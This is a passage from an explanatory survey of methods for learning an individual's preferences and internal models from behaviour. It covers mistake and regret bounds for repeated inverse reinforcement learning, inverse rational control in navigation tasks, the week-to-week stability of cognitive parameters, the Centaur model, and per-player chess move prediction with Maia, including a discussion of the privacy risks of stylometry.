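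number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the observer makes at most 1,064 mistakes, however many tasks follow.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than some constant times d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their proof, an opponent asks about one state at a time and sets R so that both answers are equally likely given everything the observer knows. The observer errs about half the time, and each answer halves the range for one state. Each pass through the states therefore causes about d/2 mistakes, and the opponent can make about log(1/ε) passes.

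So far, the person has demonstrated a complete policy. In a more realistic version, she watches the observer act and objects when a single action is more than ε worse than her best one. She then shows one run, starting from the state where the observer went wrong. If she started from the beginning, she might never reach that state, or might do worse than the observer through bad luck. A single run is a noisy sample of her policy, so the observer collects a batch of corrections before each cut. This multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1.

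### Avoiding surprises without knowing the person

An observer can stop surprising someone while knowing very little about her. If the commuter has the same errand every day, the observer can copy her first demonstration and never make another mistake. Almost all of θ remains unknown, but this doesn't matter until her errand changes.

The bound limits how many mistakes the observer makes but not when it makes them. A thousand days without a mistake may only mean that no task has depended on what the observer doesn't know. The observer can't tell whether it has finished learning, so the person has to keep checking its proposals. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could produce another mistake, the observer's guess must be within ε of θ in every state. But an observer that doesn't choose the tasks can't ensure that it reaches that point.

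They also consider an observer that can set R but only in one fixed environment. If every available policy spends the same share of time in each state, the observer learns nothing from her choices. If the policies differ but all spend the same share of time by the river, the observer may never learn how much she values the river. The same problem arises if any weighted sum of the shares for the d states is the same under every policy. If there is no such sum, a suitable series of O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks can identify θ, with greater accuracy when the policies differ more.

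### What the guarantee assumes

Amin and colleagues' results are theorems about an ideal person, and they report no experiments on real ones.

Their guarantee depends on optimal demonstrations. Suppose the observer correctly proposes the river route, but the commuter is distracted, objects and walks through the square. The observer then discards the half of the ellipsoid where the river is better, which contains the true θ. It has no rule for restoring that half, so one careless walk can mislead it permanently. A lasting bias can do the same damage, or the observer may mistake the bias for a preference. If the commuter's tastes change, her new θ may lie in a region the observer has already discarded.

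The observer must also know everything that could matter to her. Amin and colleagues let θ weight features, such as noise or greenery, instead of assigning a separate reward to every state. This makes large worlds manageable, because d is then the number of features. But suppose she avoids a street because a former boss lives there, and no feature records this. If another street has the same features, the observer can't learn to tell the two apart from her corrections, and it may repeat the mistake forever.

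Finally, she has to notice when a proposal is bad. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable, since she only has to say whether a policy is good enough, and an error she never notices arguably isn't a mistake. A missed error also doesn't corrupt the observer's model, because the observer makes no cut. This reasoning works for a tedious route, but not for a car that blocks in a neighbour after its owner has walked away. If she objects to shortfalls smaller than ε, no cut removes the true θ, but the limit on the number of corrections no longer holds.

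### Counting the total loss

A count of mistakes leaves out errors smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1, an observer's choices could fall 0.09 short of the commuter's best option in every task without counting as mistakes. Researchers who study *online inverse linear optimisation* add up the whole shortfall instead, and call the total *regret*. In each round, the observer sees a menu of options, each described by d attributes, and recommends one. It then sees which option the person takes. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, apply this to a navigation service that suggests routes and sees which ones a user drives. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, use the example of a junior doctor who learns what a senior doctor values by watching her choose treatments.

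Most early bounds on regret grew with the number of rounds, T. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of O(d ln T), using a method whose computation per round doesn't grow with T. Under this bound, average regret shrinks towards zero, but total regret can still grow without limit. Gollapudi and colleagues had a bound that didn't depend on T, but it grew exponentially with d.

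In August 2026, Dewasurendra's *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* limited the total loss to O(d) for any number of rounds, although the computation grows exponentially with d. In September, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, by Cai, Gupta and colleagues, achieved the same bound with only about d² arithmetic operations per round, plus the work of finding the best option. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main proof from a single prompt, and the researchers then verified it. Also in September, Sakaue's *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* lowered the expected loss to O(√d), but without a practical limit on computing time. Gupta and colleagues provided a method with such a limit in October. If the person's weights and each option's attributes form vectors of length at most 1, their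 method never loses more than 13√d in total. No method can guarantee less than √d.

Cai and colleagues' method keeps one estimate of θ and a record of how much it has learned in each direction. Each correction moves the estimate further in unexplored directions than in familiar ones. Gupta and colleagues' method cancels parts of this record when the estimate has moved far from where it was when the observer added those parts. Neither method rules out any possible θ, so a single bad demonstration is less dangerous than it is for the ellipsoid method.

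A limit on total loss also limits the number of mistakes, because each mistake adds more than ε to that total. The task reward R cancels in the same subtraction as before. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, as Amin and colleagues assume, Gupta and colleagues' result implies at most 12.75 × d/ε mistakes.

Another option is to keep the exact region that survives the cuts, without drawing an ellipsoid around it, and to guess its centre of gravity. Gollapudi and colleagues build on this idea. By a theorem of Grünbaum's, every cut through the centre of gravity removes at least 37 per cent of the region, whatever the number of dimensions. Applied to Amin and colleagues' problem, the volume argument then gives a much lower limit. These are the limits for ε = 0.1:

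| Numbers to learn (d) | Ellipsoid | Centre of gravity | Gupta and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,064 | 80 | 1,275 |
| 100 | about 121,000 | 804 | 12,750 |

The centre of gravity method needs by far the fewest corrections from the person. However, each cut adds another face to the region, which makes its centre harder to compute. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the computation per round in Gollapudi and colleagues' version grows at least as fast as d⁵T³. Gupta and colleagues' method takes much less computation over long runs, and its limit on corrections is smaller than the ellipsoid method's when d is large. That limit grows faster as ε shrinks, because they designed the method to reduce the total loss, not the number of mistakes.

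Errors can continue forever even when the total loss is finite, as long as they keep getting smaller. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves that they do stop in some problems where the options consist of whole numbers, such as choosing a route, where each street is either used (1) or not (0). If the person always has a single best option, the number of wrong recommendations, including those with the smallest errors, has a limit that doesn't depend on T.

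### People who don't choose the best option

Cai and colleagues' guarantee holds as long as the person's choice is at least as good, by her own standards, as the observer's recommendation, even if it isn't the best choice available. Because the guarantee is relative to her actual choices, an observer that learns from a mediocre doctor may become no better than that doctor.

If she sometimes chooses something worse than the recommendation, and her total loss from these choices is C, the bound rises from O(d) to O(d + C). The observer needs to know an upper limit on C in advance. Its steps get smaller as it learns, so its estimate can move only a limited distance in total. If bad choices move the estimate too far off, it may never recover, even if she chooses perfectly from then on. A person whose tastes keep changing could presumably use up this distance in the same way.

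Sakaue and colleagues measure how far her choices fall short of the best available ones, and call the total Δ. Their bound is again relative to what she actually did, and it includes a term that grows with √Δ. If she loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, Δ is 100 but √Δ is only 10, so small, persistent errors have a limited effect on the bound. They also note that if her choices have nothing to do with what she wants, the observer can't learn anything from them.

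Dewasurendra proves a bound of O(Δ + d) on the loss relative to the best available options. Under this bound, a hundred mistakes with a loss of 0.01 each matter no more than one mistake with a loss of 1.

People who settle for something good enough are harder to learn from. Gollapudi and colleagues consider a user who sees a short list of recommendations and picks something at least as good as the best one on the list, but not necessarily the best option available. Their bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of available options divided by the length of the list. They also construct a case with two recommendations and a huge number of options in which every algorithm does very badly.

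### Starting again with a second person

All these guarantees apply to one person. For someone new, the observer has to start again with the full ball, and the limit returns to 1,064 mistakes. Reusing the first person's final ellipsoid would usually be worse, because the new person's θ probably lies outside it and the method cannot deliberately search there.

A population prior can help by narrowing the starting region. Suppose the observer knows from other people that each of the ten numbers lies within a certain distance of the population mean:

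| Distance from the mean | Volume compared with the full range | Most mistakes (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 1 | 1,064 |
| up to 0.5 | about 1/1,000 | 912 |
| up to 0.1 | 1/10,000,000,000 | 558 |

The limit depends on the logarithm of the volume, so even a region ten billion times smaller only about halves the number of mistakes.

The starting region also has a sharp boundary, unlike the prior in partial pooling. Suppose each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the others. About 95 per cent of people are within 0.1 of the mean on any one number, but only 63 per cent are on all ten. The guarantee doesn't apply to the other 37 per cent, who are outside the region. Extending the distance to 0.15 covers 97 per cent of people and raises the limit to 647 mistakes.

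The observer gains more from a prior that reduces how many numbers it has to learn. Tran and colleagues model people as differing along a few shared dimensions. If the observer knew three such dimensions, it could treat the population average as part of R and learn only the newcomer's three weights. With each weight between −1 and 1, the limit would fall from 1,064 mistakes to 101. The observer would first have to watch many other people to find those dimensions, and it could keep surprising a newcomer who differs along a fourth.

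## Individual animals and people in laboratory tasks

The guarantees for repeated IRL depend on θ never changing. Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether people and animals have anything so stable, because the experimenter knows exactly how the task works, sets the rewards and can bring the same subject back.

### Rational choices in a misunderstood task

Laboratory subjects often do worse than they could. Inverse rational control explains this by assuming that a subject acts rationally on a model of the task that may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced the method for foraging animals. The method infers both the subject's rewards and the subject's assumptions about how the task works, whereas ordinary IRL infers only rewards.

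A wrong belief about a task can look like an odd preference. Suppose a woman steers through a virtual field with a joystick and has to stop where she saw a light. Pushing the joystick sideways turns her 90 degrees a second, but she believes it turns her only 60. To reach a light 30 degrees to her left, she pushes for half a second, turns 45 degrees and misses. An observer who assumes that she understands the joystick concludes that she prefers to stop 15 degrees to the side of lights.

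The two explanations agree about this light but not about others:

| Direction of the light | Turn if she misjudges the joystick | Turn if she prefers to go 15 degrees too far |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15° | 25° |
| 30° | 45° | 45° |
| 60° | 90° | 75° |

An observer who watches her approach lights in several directions can therefore tell which it is. But a more contrived preference, for turning one and a half times as far as the light, would still explain the same behavior as the misjudged joystick. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the observer has to rule out this preference by assumption. Inverse rational control does so by allowing only a short list of possible beliefs and rewards.

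### One policy for every possible subject

To find the internal model that best explains a subject, the observer needs to know how someone with each possible model would act. Training a separate agent for every model would take far too long. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) trains one policy that covers all of them. The internal model is a list of numbers, again called θ, but here θ includes the subject's beliefs about how the world moves and how reliable her senses are, as well as her rewards.

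1. The program draws a random θ and simulates a world that really works as θ describes.
2. An agent practises in that world. It can't see exactly where it is, so it keeps a belief, which consists of a best guess and a degree of uncertainty. After each action, it combines where the action should have taken it with a new, noisy observation.
3. A neural network takes the belief and θ as input and chooses the next action. It learns by trial and error which actions earn the most.
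4. The program draws a new θ for the next episode and repeats the process until the network acts well across the whole range.

Afterwards, the experimenter can enter any θ and see how a subject with that internal model would behave, even when that model doesn't match the real task. As with ToMnet, researchers do the compute-heavy training once and reuse the result for every later subject. Each number in θ has a meaning that the researchers chose in advance, unlike the numbers in ToMnet's embedding.

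The second stage finds the θ that fits one subject. The experimenter knows where the subject was and what she did, but not what she sensed, because the noise arises inside her nervous system. The program starts from a guess at θ and simulates 50 versions of what she might have sensed. For each version, it computes what she would have believed at every moment and how probable her recorded actions were, given those beliefs. It adjusts θ to make the sensations and actions together more probable, simulates new sensations with the improved θ, and repeats until θ converges.

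### Catching fireflies

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task that neuroscientists already use with animals. A "firefly" blinks briefly somewhere on the ground of a virtual world, and the subject must steer there and stop. The ground has no landmarks, only a flickering texture that streams past as the subject moves, so the subject has to track its position by adding up its estimated speed and turning.

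The subjects in this test were simulated, so the researchers knew their true internal models. The method recovered numbers close to the true ones from 500 fireflies per subject, with 5 to 15 recorded moments per firefly. This is a realistic amount of data, since real subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), an earlier version of the method, for tasks with separate steps, had also recovered the internal models and rewards of simulated foragers. But the simulated firefly-catchers came from the same family of models that the program searched, and a real animal may not belong to that family.

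Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reports that the fitted model captures monkeys' behaviour on the task. According to the fit, one quirk is that the monkey finds straight-ahead targets more rewarding than those to the side. The fit also indicates that when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, the monkey changes how much its beliefs rely on what it sees.

Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, fitted models to the behavior of 14 autistic people and 25 others. The parameters included how strongly each person thought the joystick moved and turned them, how noisy their senses were and how much they disliked moving the joystick. The autistic participants took more curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. In the fitted models, this came from both a belief and a preference: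 they underestimated how fast they were turning, like the woman with the joystick, and minded moving the joystick less.

For any single parameter, however, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues could separate the groups better by combining parameters. An observer may therefore be fairly sure that a person's model of the task is unusual without knowing which belief or cost makes it unusual. A dividing line chosen to separate 39 people on eight parameters will separate them to some extent by chance, so the result would be more convincing if the same line separated new participants.

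Brain recordings can separately test whether subjects err because they misunderstand the task. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied rhesus monkeys that controlled a device directly with their brain activity, and used that activity to estimate how each monkey expected the device to respond. Differences between the expected and actual responses explained roughly 65 per cent of the movement errors, which an observer might otherwise have treated as noise.

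### Ninety people over twelve weeks

To learn whether a quirk lasts, an observer has to fit a model to the same person's behavior repeatedly. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) did this on an unusually large scale. Every week for 12 weeks, participants did seven short tasks and answered questions about their mood and health. Of the 141 people who signed up online, 90 completed enough sessions to be included.

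In one task, participants chose between a small sum now and a larger one later, and in another, between a safe lottery ticket and a risky one. The other tasks tested whether they could learn which of two slot machines paid better, learn when to press a key and when to hold back, judge the direction of moving dots, spot changes in coloured squares and tell which of two piles had more coins. Schurr and colleagues fitted a standard model of behaviour to each task, which gave 19 parameters per person per week.

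They measured stability by the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), a common measure of test-retest reliability. It is the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people over time)

An ICC of 1 means that each person's value stays the same from week to week, and an ICC near 0 means that a value from one week gives almost no information about the person. The version Schurr and colleagues used also falls when everyone's values shift together, for example through practice.

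These are the median ICCs for eight of the parameters. The last two columns show how much of the variation *over time* came from practice and from how positive the person's mood was, with a dash where the analysis found no clear effect:

| Parameter | ICC | Practice | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (lottery) | 0.95 | 51% | – |
| Impatience (money now or later) | 0.93 | 21% | – |
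| Consistency of choice (money now or later) | 0.91 | 23% | 13% |
| Imprecision in judging numbers (coins) | 0.81 | 30% | – |
| Speed of gathering evidence (dots) | 0.73 | 41% | – |
| Weight on the difference in value (slot machines) | 0.49 | 43% | – |
| Tendency to act for rewards and freeze at threats (key press) | 0.48 | 23% | – |
| Rate of random responses (key press) | 0.45 | – | 14% |

Attitudes to risk and delay, the parameters closest to what IRL tries to infer, were among the most stable. Impatience was measured by k, the hyperbolic discounting parameter from the example of Alice and the doughnut shop. The inverse temperature β was nearly as stable in both tasks that measured it. The learning parameters were less consistently stable. The learning rate had an ICC of 0.90, but how strongly people followed differences in value between the slot machines changed a lot from week to week.

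Risk attitude shows why the columns should be read separately. Practice accounted for half of its change over time, but it changed little. Over the 12 weeks, people became somewhat more willing to take risks and less impatient. An observer who met them only in week 12 would have attributed their risk-taking and patience to character, although both came partly from repetition.

Mood had a clear effect on only three of the 19 parameters, and it never accounted for more than 14 per cent of the change in a parameter. The direction of its effect differed between tasks. People in a better mood chose less consistently between sums of money but made fewer random responses in the key-press task. For most parameters, the largest part of the change came from neither practice nor mood, and Schurr and colleagues could only label it noise. They suggest that other causes, such as a person's state during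 the task, might explain some of it.

They also assumed that practice and mood affected everyone in broadly similar ways. If bad moods made one participant reckless and another cautious, the analysis would have averaged the two effects. How strongly someone reacts to a bad day could itself be an idiosyncrasy, which this design could not detect.

### What reliability lets an observer predict

Suppose an observer has estimated a participant's parameter once and wants to predict its value next week. If the weekly changes are independent, the best forecast comes from partial pooling, which averages the participant's first value with the group mean and gives the first value a weight equal to the ICC.

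This forecast explains a share of next week's variation equal to the square of the ICC, which is 86 per cent for impatience (0.93²) and 24 per cent for the weight on value differences (0.49²). More sessions help, but even an observer who knew a participant's long-term average exactly could explain no more than 49 per cent of the variation in the weight on value differences, because the rest comes from how the participant differs from one week to the next.

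An observer can raise this limit by predicting the changes. Practice effects followed a regular curve that flattened over time, so the observer can subtract them, and it can ask people about their mood. The observer cannot predict the unexplained changes until someone finds their cause.

The ICCs also depend on how the observer fits the data. Schurr and colleagues' main model estimates each weekly value using all of a person's sessions, which pulls the values towards that person's average. When they treated every session as coming from a different person, all the ICCs fell, most of them to below 0.5, which researchers usually call poor. An observer meeting someone for the first time is in this weaker position because it has no other sessions to draw on.

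Schurr and colleagues simulated participants whose parameters never changed and fitted the main model to the simulated data. The ICCs were almost perfect, so the lower values in the real data indicate that people did change and that the instability was not only an effect of short tasks.

These results leave out some of the most distinctive people. In the lottery task, 32 of the 90 participants chose the safe ticket more than 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers analysed them separately. The estimation failed when both groups were fitted together, probably because their parameters were so far apart. The researchers also excluded 24 people who had not learned the key-press task. The reported stability of risk attitudes therefore applies only to people who took risks more often than those 32.

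Smaller studies found broadly similar stability in other domains. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, healthy volunteers made two visits, and their measures correlated above 0.5 between visits, often above 0.7. The least stable parameters were also those that the fitting procedure recovered poorly from simulated data. The paper notes that a change between visits need not be measurement error, since a volunteer may have been more tired the second time. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* tested stability over two weeks and found it strong for two parameters, baseline mood and how much feedback affects mood.

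These results do not show that a parameter carries over from one task to another. Schurr and colleagues fitted each task separately, and they point out that different ways of measuring risk attitude give different values and reliabilities. A participant who is reliably cautious in a lottery task may not be cautious when driving on a motorway.

### A model trained on sixty thousand people

An observer can also learn from many people at once instead of measuring a few repeatedly. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychological experiments in Psych-101, a text dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. One record might describe two slot machines and then list which one the participant chose each time and the reward received.

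They used these records to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They kept the original network fixed and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size. They called the result Centaur.

Centaur was trained on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10 per cent. The average log loss on these held-out people was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for established cognitive models designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64 per cent, Llama 56 per cent and the cognitive models 57 per cent. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where both were available.

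Centaur also generalised to some modified tasks. Its training data included slot-machine problems with two arms and some with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-armed problem, its log loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model with parameters fitted to the most similar training task.

In the comparison on held-out participants, Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for everyone, so it was a generic agent model. Centaur predicted each choice from everything the participant had already done in the session. If someone kept choosing the risky option, Centaur could adapt, while the specialised model's risk attitude stayed at the group's value. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from learning about the individual, and some from a better model of people in general. A fairer comparison would fit the specialised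 model's parameters to each participant's earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make its own choices in a task that distinguishes people who plan ahead from those who repeat whatever was rewarded. Its simulated participants included both kinds and mixtures of the two, as the human participants did. This is a good sign for Centaur as a population prior, but it doesn't show that Centaur can tell whether a particular person is a planner.

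### What the critics dispute

Most of the published criticism concerns what Centaur's predictions prove about the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Pirolli also notes that an early version of the paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version softened this claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the model predicts better than its rivals and calls Psych-101 a valuable resource.

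Research covered in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* also challenges the predictions themselves, suggesting that Centaur was mainly very good at memorising patterns. A researcher quoted there wants such models tested on tasks that draw on the same knowledge as the training tasks but were not among them. Binz and colleagues had run tests of this general kind, including the three-armed problem, so the dispute is partly over how different a new task has to be. They had not responded to Live Science's questions about the newer research when the article was published.

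Binz and colleagues' main evidence about mechanisms comes from brain scans. In 94 people who did a planning task, Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, and much better than a conventional cognitive model's. This evidence goes beyond matching behaviour, but two systems can carry the same information without processing it in the same way. The published paper leaves translating Centaur into a theory to future research.

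It gives one example of how that might work. Participants had seen experts' ratings of two products and chosen one. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the misfit score from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. Researchers can read the new model's parameters, such as how much weight a person puts on the best expert, while Centaur does not supply these directly.

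Centaur's limits in modeling individuals lie mostly in the data. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 neglects experiments with information about individual differences, and they hope to add facts such as age, personality traits and socioeconomic status to each record. Those facts would identify the groups a participant belongs to, but not how the participant differs from others in those groups. Each record also covers a single session, so Centaur would treat a participant who came back a week later as a new person unless someone included the earlier session in the new record.

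With repeated sessions like Schurr and colleagues', researchers could test this directly by giving Centaur a participant's record from an earlier week, then replacing it with another participant's record and measuring how much worse the predictions become, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with ToMnet's embeddings. The swap should make predictions of impatience much worse, because people differ reliably in how impatient they are. Predictions of the rate of random responses would worsen much less, even for a perfect observer.

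## Predicting the moves of individual chess players

Researchers have run this kind of swap on hundreds of chess players, using a model fitted to one person to predict another's moves. Chess suits the purpose because online servers record every position a player faces and the move they choose, so an observer can collect thousands of decisions from one identified person. Each player also has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses and helps the observer separate a player's own habits from those typical of their level. Chess programs have played better than any human for about twenty years, so the observer can use them to measure how bad each mistake was.

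The models in this section take a position and give a probability for each legal move. They are trained only to match the moves people played. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this by its standard name, behavioural cloning. None of these models recovers a reward function, so a model may predict that a player will launch a reckless attack, but its prediction doesn't show whether the player enjoys attacking or misjudges the danger.

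### A model for each rating band

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a neural network that predicts human moves. Its design comes from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself, but Maia is trained on human games to predict the move the person made, whether or not it was good. There are nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The games come from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500.

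The usual test is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the first 10 plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player) because many people memorize their openings. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

Each version of Maia predicted moves best for players rated near the level it had trained on, with peak accuracies of 51 to 53 per cent. Versions of the chess engine Stockfish, limited in how many moves ahead they could look, matched 33 to 41 per cent of players' moves. All the Stockfish versions predicted strong players better than weak ones, so weakening an engine doesn't make it play like a weak person. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but Jacob and colleagues found that search helped their models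 when they fitted the amount of search to groups of players.

Maia consists of nine networks, each a generic model of players in one rating band. Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), uses a single network that takes the player's rating as an embedding. The current version, Maia-3, is also a population model. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1 per cent of moves in a test where Maia-2 matches 52.0 and the original Maia 51.6. The individual models of ordinary players described below start from the older versions, so personal data might improve Maia-3 less.

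### What one player's games add

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, expected that fitting a model to one person would not improve much on Maia. They took 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games each and fine-tuned Maia for each player, which means they continued its training on that player's games. Fine-tuning worked best when every layer of the network could change. The choice of starting point among the nine versions of Maia hardly mattered, but starting from random weights gave much worse results.

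The 400 resulting models predicted their players' moves with accuracy 4 to 5 percentage points higher than the best version of Maia. The gain held throughout the game and for moves of every quality, from the best available to serious mistakes.

The habits also lasted. The researchers set aside every game from December 2020, roughly a year after the typical training game, and the models predicted those games slightly better than the earlier test games. However, the study included only players with steady ratings, which left out anyone who was improving quickly.

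The gain depended heavily on how much a person had played. For this comparison, the researchers added samples of players with fewer games:

| Games played | Nearest Maia (% of moves matched) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |

With 1,000 games, the individual model was worse than the generic one. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the network fits chance patterns in a small sample as if they were habits. The equivalent in the café example would be giving the commuter's own readings too much weight. Fine-tuning starts from what Maia learned from players in general, but nothing in this procedure keeps the model close to that starting point when there are few games. The researchers suggest pooling data across players as a remedy.

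The researchers' first attempts to model grandmasters didn't bring the same gains. The researchers conjecture that the strongest players mostly choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well.

### Recognising a player from the moves

To test how specific each model was to its player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran each of the 400 models on games by every other player. They then tried to identify who had played a set of games by picking the player whose model matched the most moves, a task called *behavioural stylometry*. Random guessing would be right 0.25 per cent of the time.

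| Games available | All moves | Without the first 10 plies | Without the first 30 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

An advantage of about 5 percentage points can single out one person in 400 because it adds up over many moves. A hundred games contain roughly 4,000 of a player's moves. If the right model matches 55 per cent of them and a wrong one 50 per cent, the right model matches 200 more moves (2,200 against 2,000). If the two models' successes were independent, chance would typically shift this difference by only about 45, so a wrong model would very rarely match more moves than the right one.

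The last column shows that the models did more than memorise each player's favourite openings. By ply 30, only about one position in 5,000 had occurred in the training games, so a model could hardly ever succeed by recalling the player's earlier move. The models still picked the right player out of 400 more than half the time. Openings do help, as the drop from 98 to 55 per cent suggests, but some of that drop comes from having fewer moves to judge by. The later positions also grow out of the player's openings, so that player's model may have had more practice with such positions than the other models had.

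In a second control, the researchers used only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 98.3 to 98.9 per cent. People memorise openings largely to avoid such mistakes, so memorised openings can't explain much of this result. The severity of the errors can't explain it either, because a simple classifier given only how much each move had worsened the player's position identified at most 1.4 per cent of players correctly. The models must have learned which mistakes a person makes as well as how bad they are.

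The fine-tuned models predicted other players' moves less accurately than Maia did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues don't give an exact figure, but they describe 50 per cent accuracy on other players and 55 per cent on the player they were tuned to as representative. Since the nearest Maia matches 52 or 53 per cent of moves, a model of one person is probably 2 or 3 percentage points worse than the generic model at predicting someone else. This is the same pattern as with the unusual commuter and the stranger.

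Keeping a separate network for each player is manageable for four hundred players, but not for everyone on Lichess. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and Sen, 2022) instead turns a player's games into an embedding and compares embeddings. This method identifies a player among thousands with 98 per cent accuracy from 100 games, but it can't predict moves.

Omi and colleagues combine the two abilities. They add 32 small sets of weight changes to one shared network, and each player has a "style vector" of 256 numbers that determines how to mix them. These sets serve much the same purpose as the shared dimensions in Tran and colleagues' method. With 100 games from a player, they identified the player among 47,864 with 94.4 per cent accuracy. For a new player, they fit only the style vector.

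Recognising players from their moves alone could compromise their privacy. An observer who already has a model of a player could identify them within a few dozen games on a second account opened to play anonymously. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that similar methods could unmask people who are trying to hide their identity, and that such unmasking has disproportionately targeted marginalised groups. They removed usernames from their own data, although the games were public. They also note that someone could use a model of a particular opponent to practise beating them.

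### Twenty games instead of five thousand

Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have done it. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes Maia4All, which needs far fewer games from each new person. Maia4All starts from Maia-2, which has one embedding for each of 11 rating bands. It works in two stages.

1. *Enrichment.* The researchers choose 100 frequent players from each rating band as prototypes and give each of these 1,100 people an embedding of their own. They then train the embeddings and the shared network together on the prototypes' games, using up to about 2,500 games per person. The network has to become more sensitive to its embedding, because it now has to tell apart people with the same rating.
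2. *Democratisation.* A second network looks at a newcomer's few games and judges which prototypes the newcomer most resembles. The newcomer's embedding starts as a weighted average of the closest ones. Training on the newcomer's moves then adjusts this embedding and leaves the shared network unchanged.

With 20 games, accuracy for unseen players rose from 51.46 per cent with Maia-2 to 53.22 per cent with Maia4All. Tang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the method missing or changed:

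| Version | 20 games (%) | 500 games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, using only the player's rating | 51.46 | 51.46 |
| Maia-2, adjusted to the player without enrichment | 51.89 | 51.95 |
| Enriched, using only the player's rating | 50.08 | 50.08 |
| Enriched, matched to prototypes but not adjusted | 51.67 | 51.80 |
| Enriched, started from the rating and adjusted | 52.49 | 53.08 |
| Full method | 53.22 | 53.65 |
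| Full method, but adjusting the shared network too | 52.97 | 53.95 |

Without enrichment, even 500 games from the newcomer added only half a point. The third row shows another drawback of specialising. After learning to model 1,100 individuals, the network was 1.4 points worse than Maia-2 at predicting a newcomer's moves when given only the player's rating. Matching the newcomer to prototypes more than made up for this, and adjusting the embedding produced most of the remaining gain.

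The last two rows show the trade-off behind partial pooling. Leaving the shared network unchanged worked better with 20 games, but 500 games provided enough evidence to change it as well.

Taking prototypes from a single skill level, whether weak, middling or strong, made predictions worse than taking them evenly from all levels. More prototypes covered a wider range of players but made it harder to find the right match, so the researchers had to compromise on the number.

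Tang and colleagues call their method, Maia4All, 250 times more data-efficient than fine-tuning, because it gained 1.8 points from 20 games and fine-tuning needed 5,000 games to gain the same amount. This comparison covers only the early part of the possible improvement. Fine-tuning gained more than 5 points for players with 40,000 games, while Maia4All gained 2.2 points from 500. The two experiments also used different players and starting models.

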